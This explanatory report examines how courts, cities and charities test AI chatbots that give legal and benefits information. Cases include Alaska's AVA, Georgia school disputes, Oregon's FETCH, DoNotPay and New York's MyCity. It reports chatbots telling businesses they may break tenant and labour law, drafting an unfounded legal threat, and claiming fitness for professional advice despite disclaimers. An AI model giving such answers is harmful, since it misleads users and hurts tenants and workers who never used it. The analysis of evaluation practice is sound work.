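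The Alaska Court System released AVA in January 2026 with a narrower scope. Its page *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* says that AVA gives information about probate but not legal advice. Users must agree to terms before they start. The court warns them that AVA may make mistakes and asks them to check each answer against the court web pages that AVA links to. This check can expose an answer that contradicts the linked page, but it won't help someone whom AVA has sent to the page for the wrong procedure. The court keeps transcripts and says that outside organisations may audit them.

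So the court moved from demanding perfection to asking bereaved people to find the remaining errors. The service may still be reasonable, because AVA makes existing web pages easier to search. Perfection was probably never possible. Thomson Reuters reports that Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, reached 99% accuracy after repeated testing, which would still fail Marz's original standard.

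### Stanford's criteria for a good answer

The courts' tests concentrate on whether answers are right. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* sets out what else an answer needs. The lab began in 2023 with 22 proposed criteria, which it asked legal aid lawyers, courthouse staff and managers of legal help websites to review. Its published list now has 24, in six groups:

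| Group | Examples of what a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Presentation | Uses plain language, shows empathy, encourages the person to act |
| Coverage | Gives steps, forms and contacts for the right place, cites the law, asks for missing facts |
| Quality | Avoids false deadlines, laws and forms, and addresses the person's actual problem |
| Source | Comes from legal experts, a public-interest body or a local organisation |
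| Warnings | Advises seeing a lawyer and admits that the answer may contain mistakes |
| Equity | Makes no assumptions based on who the person is |

Hagan's *Measuring What Matters* tested which criteria matter most in judging AI answers to legal questions. Forty-six members of the public tried AI tools and commented on them, 21 legal professionals ranked the criteria, and experts rated real AI answers. Users and professionals both gave legal citations a low priority because most people don't read them, although a tenant can use one to show her landlord that she knows her rights. Hagan concludes that an answer has to be accurate, but that knowing what to do next helps people most.

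An accurate answer can be useless or even dangerous. "Your landlord is violating tenant laws" may be true, but a tenant who reads it still doesn't know which form to file or where. In many US states, it is also true that tenants may withhold rent when a landlord neglects repairs. But the landlord may respond with an eviction case, and a tenant who got one procedural step wrong will often lose it. Hagan recommends that an answer about withholding rent explain this risk and name a tenants' organisation to call first.

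Hagan goes further and suggests that a slightly imprecise answer with clear steps can be better than a precise one without them. One of the model answers tells a tenant to respond within a short period, "often 7 days", and adds that her own deadline may differ. This could mislead a tenant who has five days and remembers only the number. The study found that the most harmful mistakes concerned procedure, such as deadlines and the names of courts, so imprecision about deadlines is especially risky. A safer answer would tell her to find the deadline on her court papers and phone the clerk the same day she reads the answer.

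Hagan found that repeated advice to consult a lawyer can discourage people from doing anything, because most don't have one. But the study was small, and Hagan asked people what they valued without following their cases, so the results cannot show how often answers with fewer warnings would have led to bad outcomes.

### Georgia's school cases

Georgia Appleseed, a nonprofit that helps families in disputes with schools, reached almost the opposite conclusion about referrals. In the group's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*, Michael Waller describes a mother whose son's elementary school had suspended him for ten days for fighting. She asked ChatGPT for help, and it assumed that the boy had a disability the school should have noticed and drafted a letter threatening legal action under federal law. Nothing she had described supported that claim. She called Georgia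 Appleseed instead of sending the letter, and her son was back at school the following week.

Waller then gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini four questions based on parents' real conversations with Seedmore, Georgia Appleseed's chatbot. The questions were about a long suspension, a foster child's enrolment, a possible need for special education and a disciplinary tribunal. A staff attorney, an advocate and an AI model scored the 12 answers without being told which chatbot each came from.

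| Chatbot | Average score out of 40 | Answers that a rater flagged as potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 31.27 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini | 28.79 | 1 of 4 |
| ChatGPT | 26.81 | 3 of 4 |

Each chatbot gave only four answers, too few to rank them, but the pattern across all 12 is more informative. All three chatbots scored 4.42 out of 5 for plain language, yet raters flagged five of the answers as potentially harmful. Parents, like the readers of the Bengali cancer booklet, could not tell from the quality of the writing whether the content was safe. The chatbots handled federal education law fairly well but rarely mentioned Georgia's own rules on hearings, which a parent needs before a tribunal. In one exception, a chatbot correctly described a Georgia bill on foster children that the legislature had passed only weeks earlier.

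The attorney's most common criticism was that the chatbot should have told the parent to seek legal help. This is compatible with Hagan's finding if the chatbot names an organisation that will answer the phone, since "Consult a lawyer" doesn't help someone who can't afford one. But Georgia Appleseed serves only about 300 families a year, and Georgia suspends or expels more than 130,000 students, so even a good referral will often lead to a waiting list.

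Georgia's five harmful answers in 12 and Nevada's 1% do not show that court chatbots are 40 times safer, because the two figures were measured differently. Waller wrote detailed questions about the situations that Georgia Appleseed sees most often and counted an answer as harmful if any one rater objected, while the Nevada figure covers whatever people asked. Georgia Appleseed also has its own chatbot, Seedmore, to promote and did not include it in the test. Putting the same questions to all the chatbots, including Seedmore, would give a fair comparison.

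### The fact that nobody asks for

In the mother's case, a lawyer would have asked whether anyone had ever evaluated her son for a disability. Steenhuis and Harvey studied whether software can learn to ask such questions. One of them recalls a first client who said that a voodoo doll was harming her. By asking further questions, the lawyer learned that a housemate was making violent threats, and helped her get a restraining order.

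FETCH is software that sorts requests for legal help so that the Oregon State Bar can refer each person to a suitable lawyer. To test it, its developers created 200 short scenarios, each with one hidden fact that should change the type of case. For example, a woman wants to separate from her partner after "a lot of disagreements", and the hidden fact is that the partner has cut off her access to their bank account. An experienced attorney reviewed the scenarios. FETCH asked a question that would have brought out the hidden fact in 138 of them, or 69%. In those 138 cases, the extra information corrected 18 wrong classifications and made four right ones wrong.

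The average conceals a serious gap:

| Type of scenario | How often FETCH asked the question that mattered |
|---|---|
| Drink-driving charge or licence dispute | 20 of 20 |
| Tenant or landlord | 19 of 20 |
| Debtor or creditor | 11 of 20 |
| Employment claim or state agency hearing | 4 of 20 |
| Separation or domestic violence | 2 of 20 |

FETCH almost never asked about abuse, even though experts recommend screening for domestic violence in every family law case. The two times it did ask, it classified the case correctly. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest adding fixed sets of questions for such subjects. This seems right, because a lawyer can write and check a fixed question in advance, so the software doesn't have to generate it. Real applicants may also get worse results than the test suggests. The test used another model to determine whether the hidden fact answered FETCH's question, but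 a frightened person may not answer truthfully.

The study also shows why courts can't easily avoid the labour that exhausted Alaska's team. After Steenhuis and Harvey rewrote FETCH's instructions, its pass rate from an AI grader rose from 84% to 90%. But an attorney who compared 146 pairs of questions slightly preferred the older version, by 79 to 64, and mostly liked neither. Adding GPT-5, a more capable model, pleased the bar's staff much more, at an expected cost of $300 a year. Newer models may ask even better questions, but a high pass rate from an AI grader is weak evidence that they do.

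FETCH's mistakes can do serious harm even though it gives no legal advice. The Stanford Legal Design Lab, which worked on a similar tool with a legal aid society in San Bernardino, California, notes that people wrongly screened out at intake effectively have no access to justice.

### Rules against unauthorised practice

US states prohibit people without a law licence from doing legal work, which is called unauthorised practice of law. The restriction is meant to protect people from bad advice, but its boundary is vague. Bonardi and Branting (2024), in *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants*, recount that an American Bar Association task force tried to define the practice of law in 2003 and concluded that it could not. In 2024 a New York task force resorted to "You know it when you see it" as a definition.

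AVA can describe probate but may not tell a widow what to do in her case, because giving legal advice generally counts as practising law and giving legal information doesn't. This distinction protects the deployer better than it protects her. An explanation of every type of probate case counts as information, but she still has to work out which type applies to her, and she needed help with that. Porcaro adds that people who approach a legal aid organisation expect more than information and disclose sensitive facts to get it.

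The UK does not restrict legal advice to lawyers in this way, so chatbots there have more freedom, but this has not produced good evidence about them. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, mapped 45 AI tools in use or development in UK civil, family and administrative justice and found public evaluations of only a small minority. Sargeant also found no study of how any AI-assisted process had affected the people whose cases it dealt with. Many of the tools are for staff, but the gap suggests that lifting a ban doesn't by itself lead anyone to measure quality.

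American reformers have proposed several ways to loosen the rules. *ChatGPT, Esq.*, an article included in training materials from the New York State Unified Court System, proposes reducing them to a limit on who may claim to be a lawyer. People who received bad advice could then sue under tort law, which covers compensation for harm. This would let useful chatbots answer directly, but a tenant who couldn't afford a lawyer for her eviction case would need one to sue over the chatbot's bad advice.

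A regulatory sandbox suspends rules for approved providers while they operate under supervision. Utah's Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020. It admitted companies that the usual rules would have excluded and collected data on complaints and harm to consumers. But complaints undercount legal mistakes, because clients who never learn that they had a defence won't know to complain that it was missed.

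### Certifying one task at a time

Bonardi and Branting want regulators to certify legal AI assistants and exempt the certified ones from rules against unauthorised legal practice. Each certificate would cover particular capabilities, so an assistant might be certified to identify the deadline for answering an eviction case but not to draft a custody agreement. It would have to reach a set accuracy on a public benchmark, a collection of test questions with known answers. The regulator would set the required accuracy or delegate that decision to an outside certifier.

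The proposal has advantages over what courts do now. An independent body would choose the threshold before seeing the results, and one certificate could save dozens of courts from each having to write their own 91 questions. A certified assistant could also give advice, which Alaska's can't.

Public benchmarks have problems, some of which Bonardi and Branting acknowledge. Most of the benchmarks needed did not exist when they wrote. A model may also have seen the questions during training, which would inflate its score, though a regulator could prevent this by keeping some questions secret. FETCH points to a deeper problem, which is that frightened tenants often leave out facts needed to answer their questions, while benchmark questions normally include them. An assistant could score 99% on complete questions and still fail these tenants, so certification should also test whether it asks for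 missing facts.

Bar associations help set the rules for legal practice in many places. They have the expertise to spot a bad answer, but some of their members compete with chatbots for paying clients, which gives the associations an interest in setting the standard for chatbots too high. The decision would be fairer if legal aid staff and people who have represented themselves also took part.

### The DoNotPay order

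DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". By January 2024, lawsuits over unauthorised practice of law had already hampered its services, according to a report by the Stanford Legal Design Lab. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, instead used the law on deceptive advertising. In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed or retained lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features.

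DoNotPay settled without admitting liability. The FTC's final order, in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order also bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

The order's requirement is useful, since a company that claims its product equals a lawyer should have compared its work with a lawyer's. But the order covers only advertising claims. A company that labels its chatbot "legal information only" makes no such claim, so the FTC would find it harder to pursue, even if the chatbot gave the same wrong deadline. The remedy also came late. Someone who subscribed in 2021 and lost a case that year would have waited more than three years for a warning, and by then she could probably no longer appeal.

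### A lawyer's standard or better than nothing

Bonardi and Branting ask whether a chatbot's advice is better than nothing, which is what most unrepresented litigants would otherwise get. They argue that providing a lawyer for everyone has not worked and never will, because the need is too large. If they are right, a very high standard also harms the people who have to wait for a chatbot to meet it. While Alaska spent more than a year testing AVA, bereaved families had to rely on the court's existing help or ask a general chatbot that no court had checked.

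The main argument against a lower standard is that it could create two grades of legal help. People with money would have a lawyer who asks about the broken heater, and everyone else would have software that passed a 16-question test. This arrangement could easily become permanent. LawDroid's founder told NBC News that 20 questions to AVA could cost about 11 cents, and a court with a tight budget may question whether to keep paying staff to answer the phone.

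A chatbot can also be better than nothing on average but leave some people worse off. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 tenants would answer an eviction case in time without help. A chatbot persuades another 200 to respond but gives 1% of users a wrong deadline, so three of the original 300 miss theirs. The chatbot does far more good than harm, and most tenants would want it, but those three households lose by default because they trusted it.

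Different kinds of chatbot answers probably need different standards. Deadlines, form numbers and court addresses are limited in number, so a lawyer can approve them in advance and the software can insert them verbatim. Marz's demand for perfection is reasonable for these details, though the software must still pick the right entry. A general explanation of probate can be somewhat imprecise if it comes with a working phone number. When the answer depends on something the user may not volunteer, such as violence at home, the chatbot should ask fixed questions or pass the person to a human.

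Porcaro argues that a court should compare its chatbot with every other kind of help the court could offer. A court could put the same 100 questions to its website, its helpline staff, a general chatbot and its own chatbot, and have lawyers grade the answers blind. If the court's chatbot did no better than the general one, the court would have little reason to run it.

### Who answers for a missed deadline

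The person who misses the deadline loses the case first, whoever gave her the date. Whether anyone else must answer for it depends on the arrangement:

| Where the wrong date came from | Who judged the source good enough | Who answers for the missed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer | The state that licensed the lawyer | The lawyer, who can face a malpractice claim and discipline |
| A court's chatbot | The court | Mostly the user, unless a judge reopens her case |
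| A legal aid charity's chatbot | The charity | Possibly the charity, depending on its terms and state law |
| A general chatbot | The developer | Mostly the user, because a claim against the developer would be uncertain |
| A company in a sandbox | The regulator that admitted it | The company, which can also lose its permission |
| A certified assistant | The regulator or its certifier | Undecided unless the certificate requires insurance or compensation |
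| A company that advertised falsely | The company, until the FTC intervened | The company, but to the FTC and usually too late for the case |

Organizations can be liable for what their chatbots tell people. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) cite a British Columbia ruling that held Air Canada liable for misinformation from its own chatbot. A litigant would find it harder to win such a claim against a court over its chatbot. Air Canada's customer had bought a ticket and could show what the mistake cost, whereas the tenant paid nothing for the answer and would have to prove that she would otherwise have won her eviction case. US states also have broad immunity from lawsuits.

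A judge can sometimes set aside a default judgment and let the case start again, a remedy that airlines and software companies lack. A court that offers a chatbot could announce that a wrong deadline from the chatbot will count as a good reason for doing this. The tenant would still need proof of what the chatbot told her. Alaska's court keeps transcripts but tells users not to enter their names, so it may be unable to find hers. It also lets users take screenshots, but she would have to think to take one while she still believed the answer.

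## New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot for business owners could harm people who had never used it as well as its users, whereas a court chatbot that gives a tenant the wrong deadline harms the person who asked. If a landlord asked whether he had to accept a tenant with a housing voucher, and the chatbot wrongly answered no, the tenant could lose the flat.

### The launch

Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, a website meant to bring the city's services together. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office said the chatbot drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses, and promised owners "actionable and trusted information" on subjects such as complying with regulations and avoiding fines.

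At the launch event, Adams argued that the chatbot's answers would be correct because it could use only information the city knew to be accurate (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). But accurate sources don't guarantee accurate answers, as Alaska's court found when it tested its own chatbot.

Members of the mayor's Small Business Advisory Commission had taken part in user research. Matt Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, said the city had "used the business community to make sure that it was right". Business owners can tell whether a website saves them time, but they need the chatbot because they don't know the rules, so they can't tell whether its answers are right. No speaker at the launch mentioned consulting tenants or workers.

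The city also had no settled way of approving such a tool. In February 2023, an audit by the state comptroller warned that the city lacked adequate AI guidelines, according to The Forum, a local newspaper. On the day it announced the chatbot, the city published its plan to develop a framework for evaluating AI tools. It issued preliminary guidance on generative AI in early 2024, according to its progress report (New York City, 2024).

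### The Markup's tests

On 29 March 2024, The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. HackerNoon later republished the article, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026). Reporters had asked the chatbot questions a landlord or business owner might ask and compared its answers with the law. Rosalind Black, housing director at Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot herself and found the errors about lockouts and rent.

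| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives | Tenants |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage | Workers |
| Must employers tell staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes | Workers |
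| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, since 2020 | Customers without bank accounts |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days | Tenants |
| Is there any limit on rent? | No | Yes, for many rent-stabilised flats | Tenants |

These were not obscure rules. Quartz notes that the ban on refusing tenants because they receive rental assistance dates from 2008.

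The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten members of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been right half the time, and each answer had been independent of the others, the chance of ten wrong answers would have been about one in 1,000. If it had been right a quarter of the time, the chance would have been about 6%. The error was therefore very unlikely to be a fluke, at least in the version running at the time.

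The tests are much weaker evidence of the chatbot's overall accuracy. The reporters chose their own questions, and the article doesn't include the number of questions or correct answers. A spokesperson for the city's technology office said the chatbot had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers". The reporters' findings and the city's claim could both be true if most people asked about permits and opening hours. To estimate overall accuracy, the city would have needed lawyers to grade a random sample of real questions and answers, much as the Duke class did for Nevada's courts. But the city didn't need that estimate to see that the chatbot was unsafe on housing and employment law.

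### The mayor keeps it running

Adams defended the chatbot at a press conference on 2 April, saying "You can't stay in the lab forever" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2024). He accepted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but argued that the city could find such faults only by letting people use it. He also said that problems found in use might sometimes justify taking a tool down, without saying how serious they would have to be.

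Adams had a point, since Utah's AI prescribing pilots also learn from real use. But in Utah a physician checks the first prescriptions in advance, while nobody checked MyCity's answers before a landlord acted on them.

Ingrid Lewis-Martin, Mayor Adams's chief adviser, compared the chatbot with MapQuest, an online map service that gave poor directions in its early days. Unlike a driver who takes a wrong turn, a landlord who wrongly turns away a tenant may never discover the mistake, and the tenant is the one harmed by it. Another official objected that many of the published questions had nothing to do with small businesses. When a reporter asked about schedule changes, Adams agreed that they were a small business question.

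The chatbot was still giving dangerous answers the next day. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that it wrongly suggested employers could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for not disclosing a pregnancy. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible". The city had other ways to offer help. Ted Ross, chief information officer of Los Angeles, told Offenhartz that his city's chatbots used carefully selected content and no large language model. Such chatbots can answer fewer questions, but staff can check what they contain.

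### Disclaimers for the wrong people

When The Markup ran its tests, a small note on the page warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". But the page also said the chatbot was trained to provide official information, which gave users little reason to doubt it. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, also from The Markup, reports that the city strengthened the warning within days of the original article. The new text called the chatbot a beta product, meaning it was still in testing, and told users to double-check its answers and not treat them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked, however, the chatbot said it could be used for professional business advice.

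The city later made users accept the chatbot's limitations before asking a question. The warning may have made some business owners more careful, which was useful because an owner who follows a wrong answer can be fined. But answers were often difficult to check because the chatbot left out the links it was supposed to provide, and owners had less reason to check an answer they liked.

The warning did not protect tenants and workers, even when the user accepted it. Suppose a restaurant owner accepts the terms, asks the chatbot about tips and then starts keeping $50 of a waiter's tips each week. The waiter never saw the warning or agreed to the terms, and he may not even know that the owner consulted a chatbot. He can complain about the missing tips if he knows his rights. California's notice to patients at least reaches the person whose health is at stake.

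The city's feedback form had the same weakness because it relied on users to report mistakes. A business owner told that he could keep his workers' tips was unlikely to complain, so errors that favoured users at someone else's expense were the hardest to detect through feedback.

It is unclear how much harm the answers caused. The Markup found no case of a business acting on one, and acknowledged that such cases would be hard to identify. A rejected tenant would usually have no way to trace the landlord's decision to the chatbot.

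The city also corrected some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would answer, which could protect people who never saw the disclaimer. For example, a landlord who asked about vouchers might get no answer instead of a wrong one. But limits that are too broad make the chatbot less useful, and in 2025 auditors found it refusing questions it was meant to answer.

### The Comptroller's audit

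Brad Lander, then the city comptroller, audited all of MyCity, on which the city had spent more than $100 million. His *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on 30 December 2025, concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information.

Auditors asked the chatbot about ordinary city procedures, repeated questions that journalists had shown to cause problems, and tested how it handled inappropriate content and languages other than English. The published examples mostly concern inconsistency. When auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It gave a useful answer about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could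 also change the answer. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

The chatbot's users changed in March 2025, when the city added material from 311, its general information service, so residents could ask about matters such as cash assistance and childcare. The people asking those questions were often the ones affected by the answers. The technology office analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 about government services and programmes, including five about childcare.

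The auditors did not publish an accuracy rate from their own tests, and they acknowledged that they could not generalize from their results to all the chatbot's answers. Their examples don't show whether the city had corrected the answers about tips and vouchers. The audit is therefore good evidence that the chatbot's answers were inconsistent, but it gives little indication of how often they were wrong.

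The technology office claimed more than 95% accuracy. The auditors objected that the office had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of exchanges recorded, not the number of questions asked. They calculated a rate between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Users asked about 1,100 questions a month that summer, so about 55 a month would lack an accurate answer at 95% accuracy, and about 167 at 84.8%. Both calculations relied on the office's own grading of the answers, which the auditors distrusted because its August report recorded no inconsistent answers.

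The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August, 70 users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 50 of them were dissatisfied. The auditors reported this as 71% negative feedback. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which roughly matches 50 complaints among some 2,200 questions. Neither figure measures accuracy. The auditors' figure may also exaggerate dissatisfaction, because unhappy users are more likely to click, while the office's figure counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied.

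### Testing for speed

The city had a policy on testing public websites before release. The criteria discussed in the audit mainly concern speed. Simple pages must respond in under three seconds on average and within five seconds 90% of the time. The application must also function as expected throughout the test, and managers must approve the results. Opening the chat window took more than 24 seconds in the office's tests, which the auditors considered a failure. The office replied that this was a complex transaction, for which the policy allows an average of 30 seconds.

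None of the criteria that either side quotes requires correct answers. A chatbot that answered quickly could therefore pass even if it wrongly told landlords to refuse vouchers.

The audit's seventh recommendation addressed this gap by calling for structured adversarial testing, also known as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The office disagreed with all seven, and gave its reasons in a response attached to the report:

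| What the auditors recommended | Why the technology office disagreed |
|---|---|
| Review whether to continue, change or end MyCity | It rejected the findings behind this, though it welcomed a review of how MyCity fitted the new mayor's priorities |
| Write a detailed plan with requirements, deadlines and costs | It planned in short cycles and considered the auditors' approach too rigid |
| Set up a dedicated project management team | At least 15 project management roles already existed |
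| Hold vendors to their deadlines, budgets and deliverables | It already did, and contracts allowed it to drop or replace deliverables |
| Alert or stop childcare applicants who appear ineligible | Only social services agencies may decide eligibility, and software can't handle all the exceptions |
| Meet the city's minimum performance standards | MyCity already met them |
| Carry out structured adversarial testing of the chatbot | It already did, and the chatbot was 95 to 99% accurate |

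On the last point, the office said it reviewed the chatbot's answers every week and that generative AI could never be perfectly consistent. It also accused the auditors of relying on isolated examples. That criticism is partly fair, since the auditors published only a handful, but the office was in the best position to provide better evidence. It gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test as proof of adversarial testing, but the summary didn't show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate answers.

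A useful adversarial test would have included people who represent tenants and workers. An employment lawyer would think to ask whether a boss can keep tips, and Black found serious housing errors as soon as she tried the chatbot. The office could also have set a threshold, separate from the overall average, for answers that might lead a user to violate someone else's rights.

### Removal

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams in January 2026. At a press conference about the city's $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars, though he admitted that the saving could not close the gap. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, a member of his transition team had seen the outlet's reporting and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that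 the "beta test has ended". The chatbot had never left testing, and technology officials had told the auditors that they had no plans to change that.

The city removed the chatbot about 22 months after The Markup's first article. The reporting mattered, but the new mayor justified the decision largely by the chatbot's cost, so a cheaper one with the same errors might have lasted longer.

### Who could have stopped it

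The technology office could have held the chatbot back before launch, but it was responsible for both building the system and overseeing the city's use of AI. Its partners also wanted to proceed. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company Nuvalence worked on the chatbot, recalled that conversations with the Department of Small Business Services were always about "How do we get to yes?" He said they worked through concerns, but not to slow things down.

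Adams could have suspended the chatbot the day the March 2024 article appeared. He had promised correct information at the launch, so suspending it would have meant admitting a public failure. Microsoft, which supplied the underlying technology, said it was working with the city to improve the answers. The comptroller could examine records that journalists could not see but could only recommend changes, and the technology office declined to make any. Tenants and workers had no formal say at any stage.

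Journalists found the errors because they asked whether the answers were legal and had no stake in the launch. The auditor could compare the office's accuracy claims with its own records. The election replaced the mayor who had defended the chatbot with one who had no reason to defend it. None of this required unusual technical skill. The city could have asked a housing lawyer and an employment lawyer to test the chatbot for an afternoon before the launch, and agreed to delay the launch if they found serious errors.

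A follow-up audit by the state comptroller on 27 August 2026 found that the city's technology office had still not developed requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy, according to Smart Cities Dive. The audit also criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). The office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of AI tools.

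Mamdani's administration has proposed stricter rules for private companies. Companies would have to tell customers when a chatbot is answering, offer them a human instead, and avoid repeatedly giving them incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The rules would help a business owner who asks a company's chatbot for advice, but not a waiter who loses his tips because the owner followed the answer, since the waiter isn't the customer.

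## A chatbot for food-benefit caseworkers in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, a chatbot answers caseworkers' questions about public benefits, and the caseworkers can correct a mistake before a client acts on it, a check that New York's chatbot lacked. The caseworkers work for nonprofits and help people apply for benefits such as the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit, which California calls CalFresh. They can't decide claims, and many of them cover a dozen programmes or more, so they can't be experts in each.

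Clients often can't tell whether the advice is right. Suppose a retired woman takes a taxi to each hospital appointment. Because of her age, CalFresh lets her deduct the fares from her income, which may raise her benefit. If her caseworker wrongly says the fares don't count, she will leave them off the form and may receive too little every month without knowing it.

Nava, a company that builds software for government programmes, developed the chatbot to help caseworkers with such questions. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested what caseworkers do with suggestions of this kind, including wrong ones.

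### An experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions

The researchers started from federal records of mistakes that SNAP agencies often make, such as ignoring income a client has reported. They had GPT-4 write questions about these mistakes. Auditors who had checked SNAP cases for two states then revised the questions, and two auditors confirmed each answer. This produced a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, each with four or five options.

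Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 of these questions. They had four years' experience on average, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. The researchers randomly assigned 31 of them to work alone and the other 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question.

Language models wrote the chatbot's right and wrong suggestions in advance, and the researchers and SNAP experts picked the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one. This let the researchers set the accuracy of each participant's chatbot anywhere from 53% to 100%. The design will date more slowly than most tests of AI because the results don't depend on how good any particular model was in 2025.

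| Suggestions the caseworkers saw | Number of caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| Right 53 to 73% of the time | 26 | 57% |
| Right 80 to 93% of the time | 17 | 73% |
| Right 96 to 100% of the time | 51 | 76% |

Even poor chatbots helped caseworkers on average, but the worst of them was still right slightly more often than caseworkers working alone.

More strikingly, scores levelled off. Caseworkers with almost perfect suggestions still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The plateau was clearest on hard questions, where caseworkers scored 22% alone and only 65% when every suggestion was right. The three-point gap between the two best groups in the table could easily be due to chance, but it is small either way.

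Caseworkers rejected good advice and accepted bad advice because they couldn't tell them apart. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and they didn't agree noticeably more with good chatbots than with bad ones. Experience made little difference. Caseworkers who thought the chatbot was accurate scored higher, but probably only because following it more often tended to raise their scores, however good it was.

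The suggestions didn't save time either. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

### The errors a chatbot adds

Gosciak and colleagues measured the harm from wrong suggestions using the 35 questions for which some participants had seen one. On average, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points compared with no suggestion. The drop was largest on easy questions, which caseworkers got right 75% of the time on their own but only about 30% of the time after seeing a wrong suggestion.

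These results make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before it does more good than harm. If it is right with probability *p*, the caseworker's expected accuracy is

*p* × (accuracy after a right suggestion) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy after a wrong one)

The chatbot breaks even when this equals the caseworker's accuracy alone.

| Questions | Alone | After a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Chatbot breaks even if right |
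|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | About 82% of the time |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | About 17% of the time |

A chatbot has to be right more than 80% of the time to avoid making caseworkers less accurate on easy questions. Almost any chatbot is worth having for hard questions, because caseworkers know too little about them for its mistakes to do much harm.

A chatbot that passes the break-even point still creates new errors. Suppose caseworkers answer 1,000 easy questions with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Its 900 right suggestions lead to 90 more correct answers than the caseworkers would have given alone, and its 100 wrong suggestions lead to about 45 fewer. The caseworkers' accuracy rises from 75% to 79.5%, but about 45 clients receive wrong advice that they would not have received without the chatbot.

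The figures for easy questions are rough, because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The experts also chose wrong answers that seemed plausible, so typical chatbot mistakes may be less persuasive. The suggestions came without sources, whereas the real chatbot quotes the rules it relies on, according to Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot*. A caseworker who reads the quotation might notice when it doesn't support the answer. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether citations help.

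Participants' attention is harder to interpret. Midway through the test, the researchers included a question that told participants to choose an answer they would otherwise avoid, and 37% missed the instruction. Those who missed it didn't score significantly worse than the others. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results, arguing that real caseworkers are also busy and distracted, which seems reasonable.

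### A threshold for the chatbot and the caseworker together

Nava's actual chatbot got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, but caseworkers who saw suggestions of roughly that quality scored 73%. Clients get the caseworker's answer, so a charity that approved the chatbot for meeting a reasonable threshold of 85% could still give clients less accurate answers. Deployers therefore have to test the tool and its human reviewer together. Many arrangements for using AI, including the federal rule on machine translation, assume that a professional will catch the AI's mistakes, but deployers rarely measure how many the professional catches.

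Even 85% probably overstates the chatbot's accuracy in daily work. When the researchers asked it the same questions without the answer options, it got 76% right, partly because it focused on irrelevant details.

A better threshold would have two parts. Caseworkers using the chatbot should beat caseworkers working alone by an agreed amount. The threshold should also limit how often the chatbot turns a caseworker's right answer into a wrong one, because large gains on hard questions can hide losses on easy ones. Testing the second part requires a comparison group and some deliberately wrong suggestions, since a good chatbot may make too few mistakes of its own to measure their effect.

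Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers might avoid the chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible. This would prevent some serious errors. But many of those questions are hard, and the chatbot helps most with hard questions, so avoiding it could leave clients with worse advice. It might be better to require caseworkers to read the rule itself before answering such questions.

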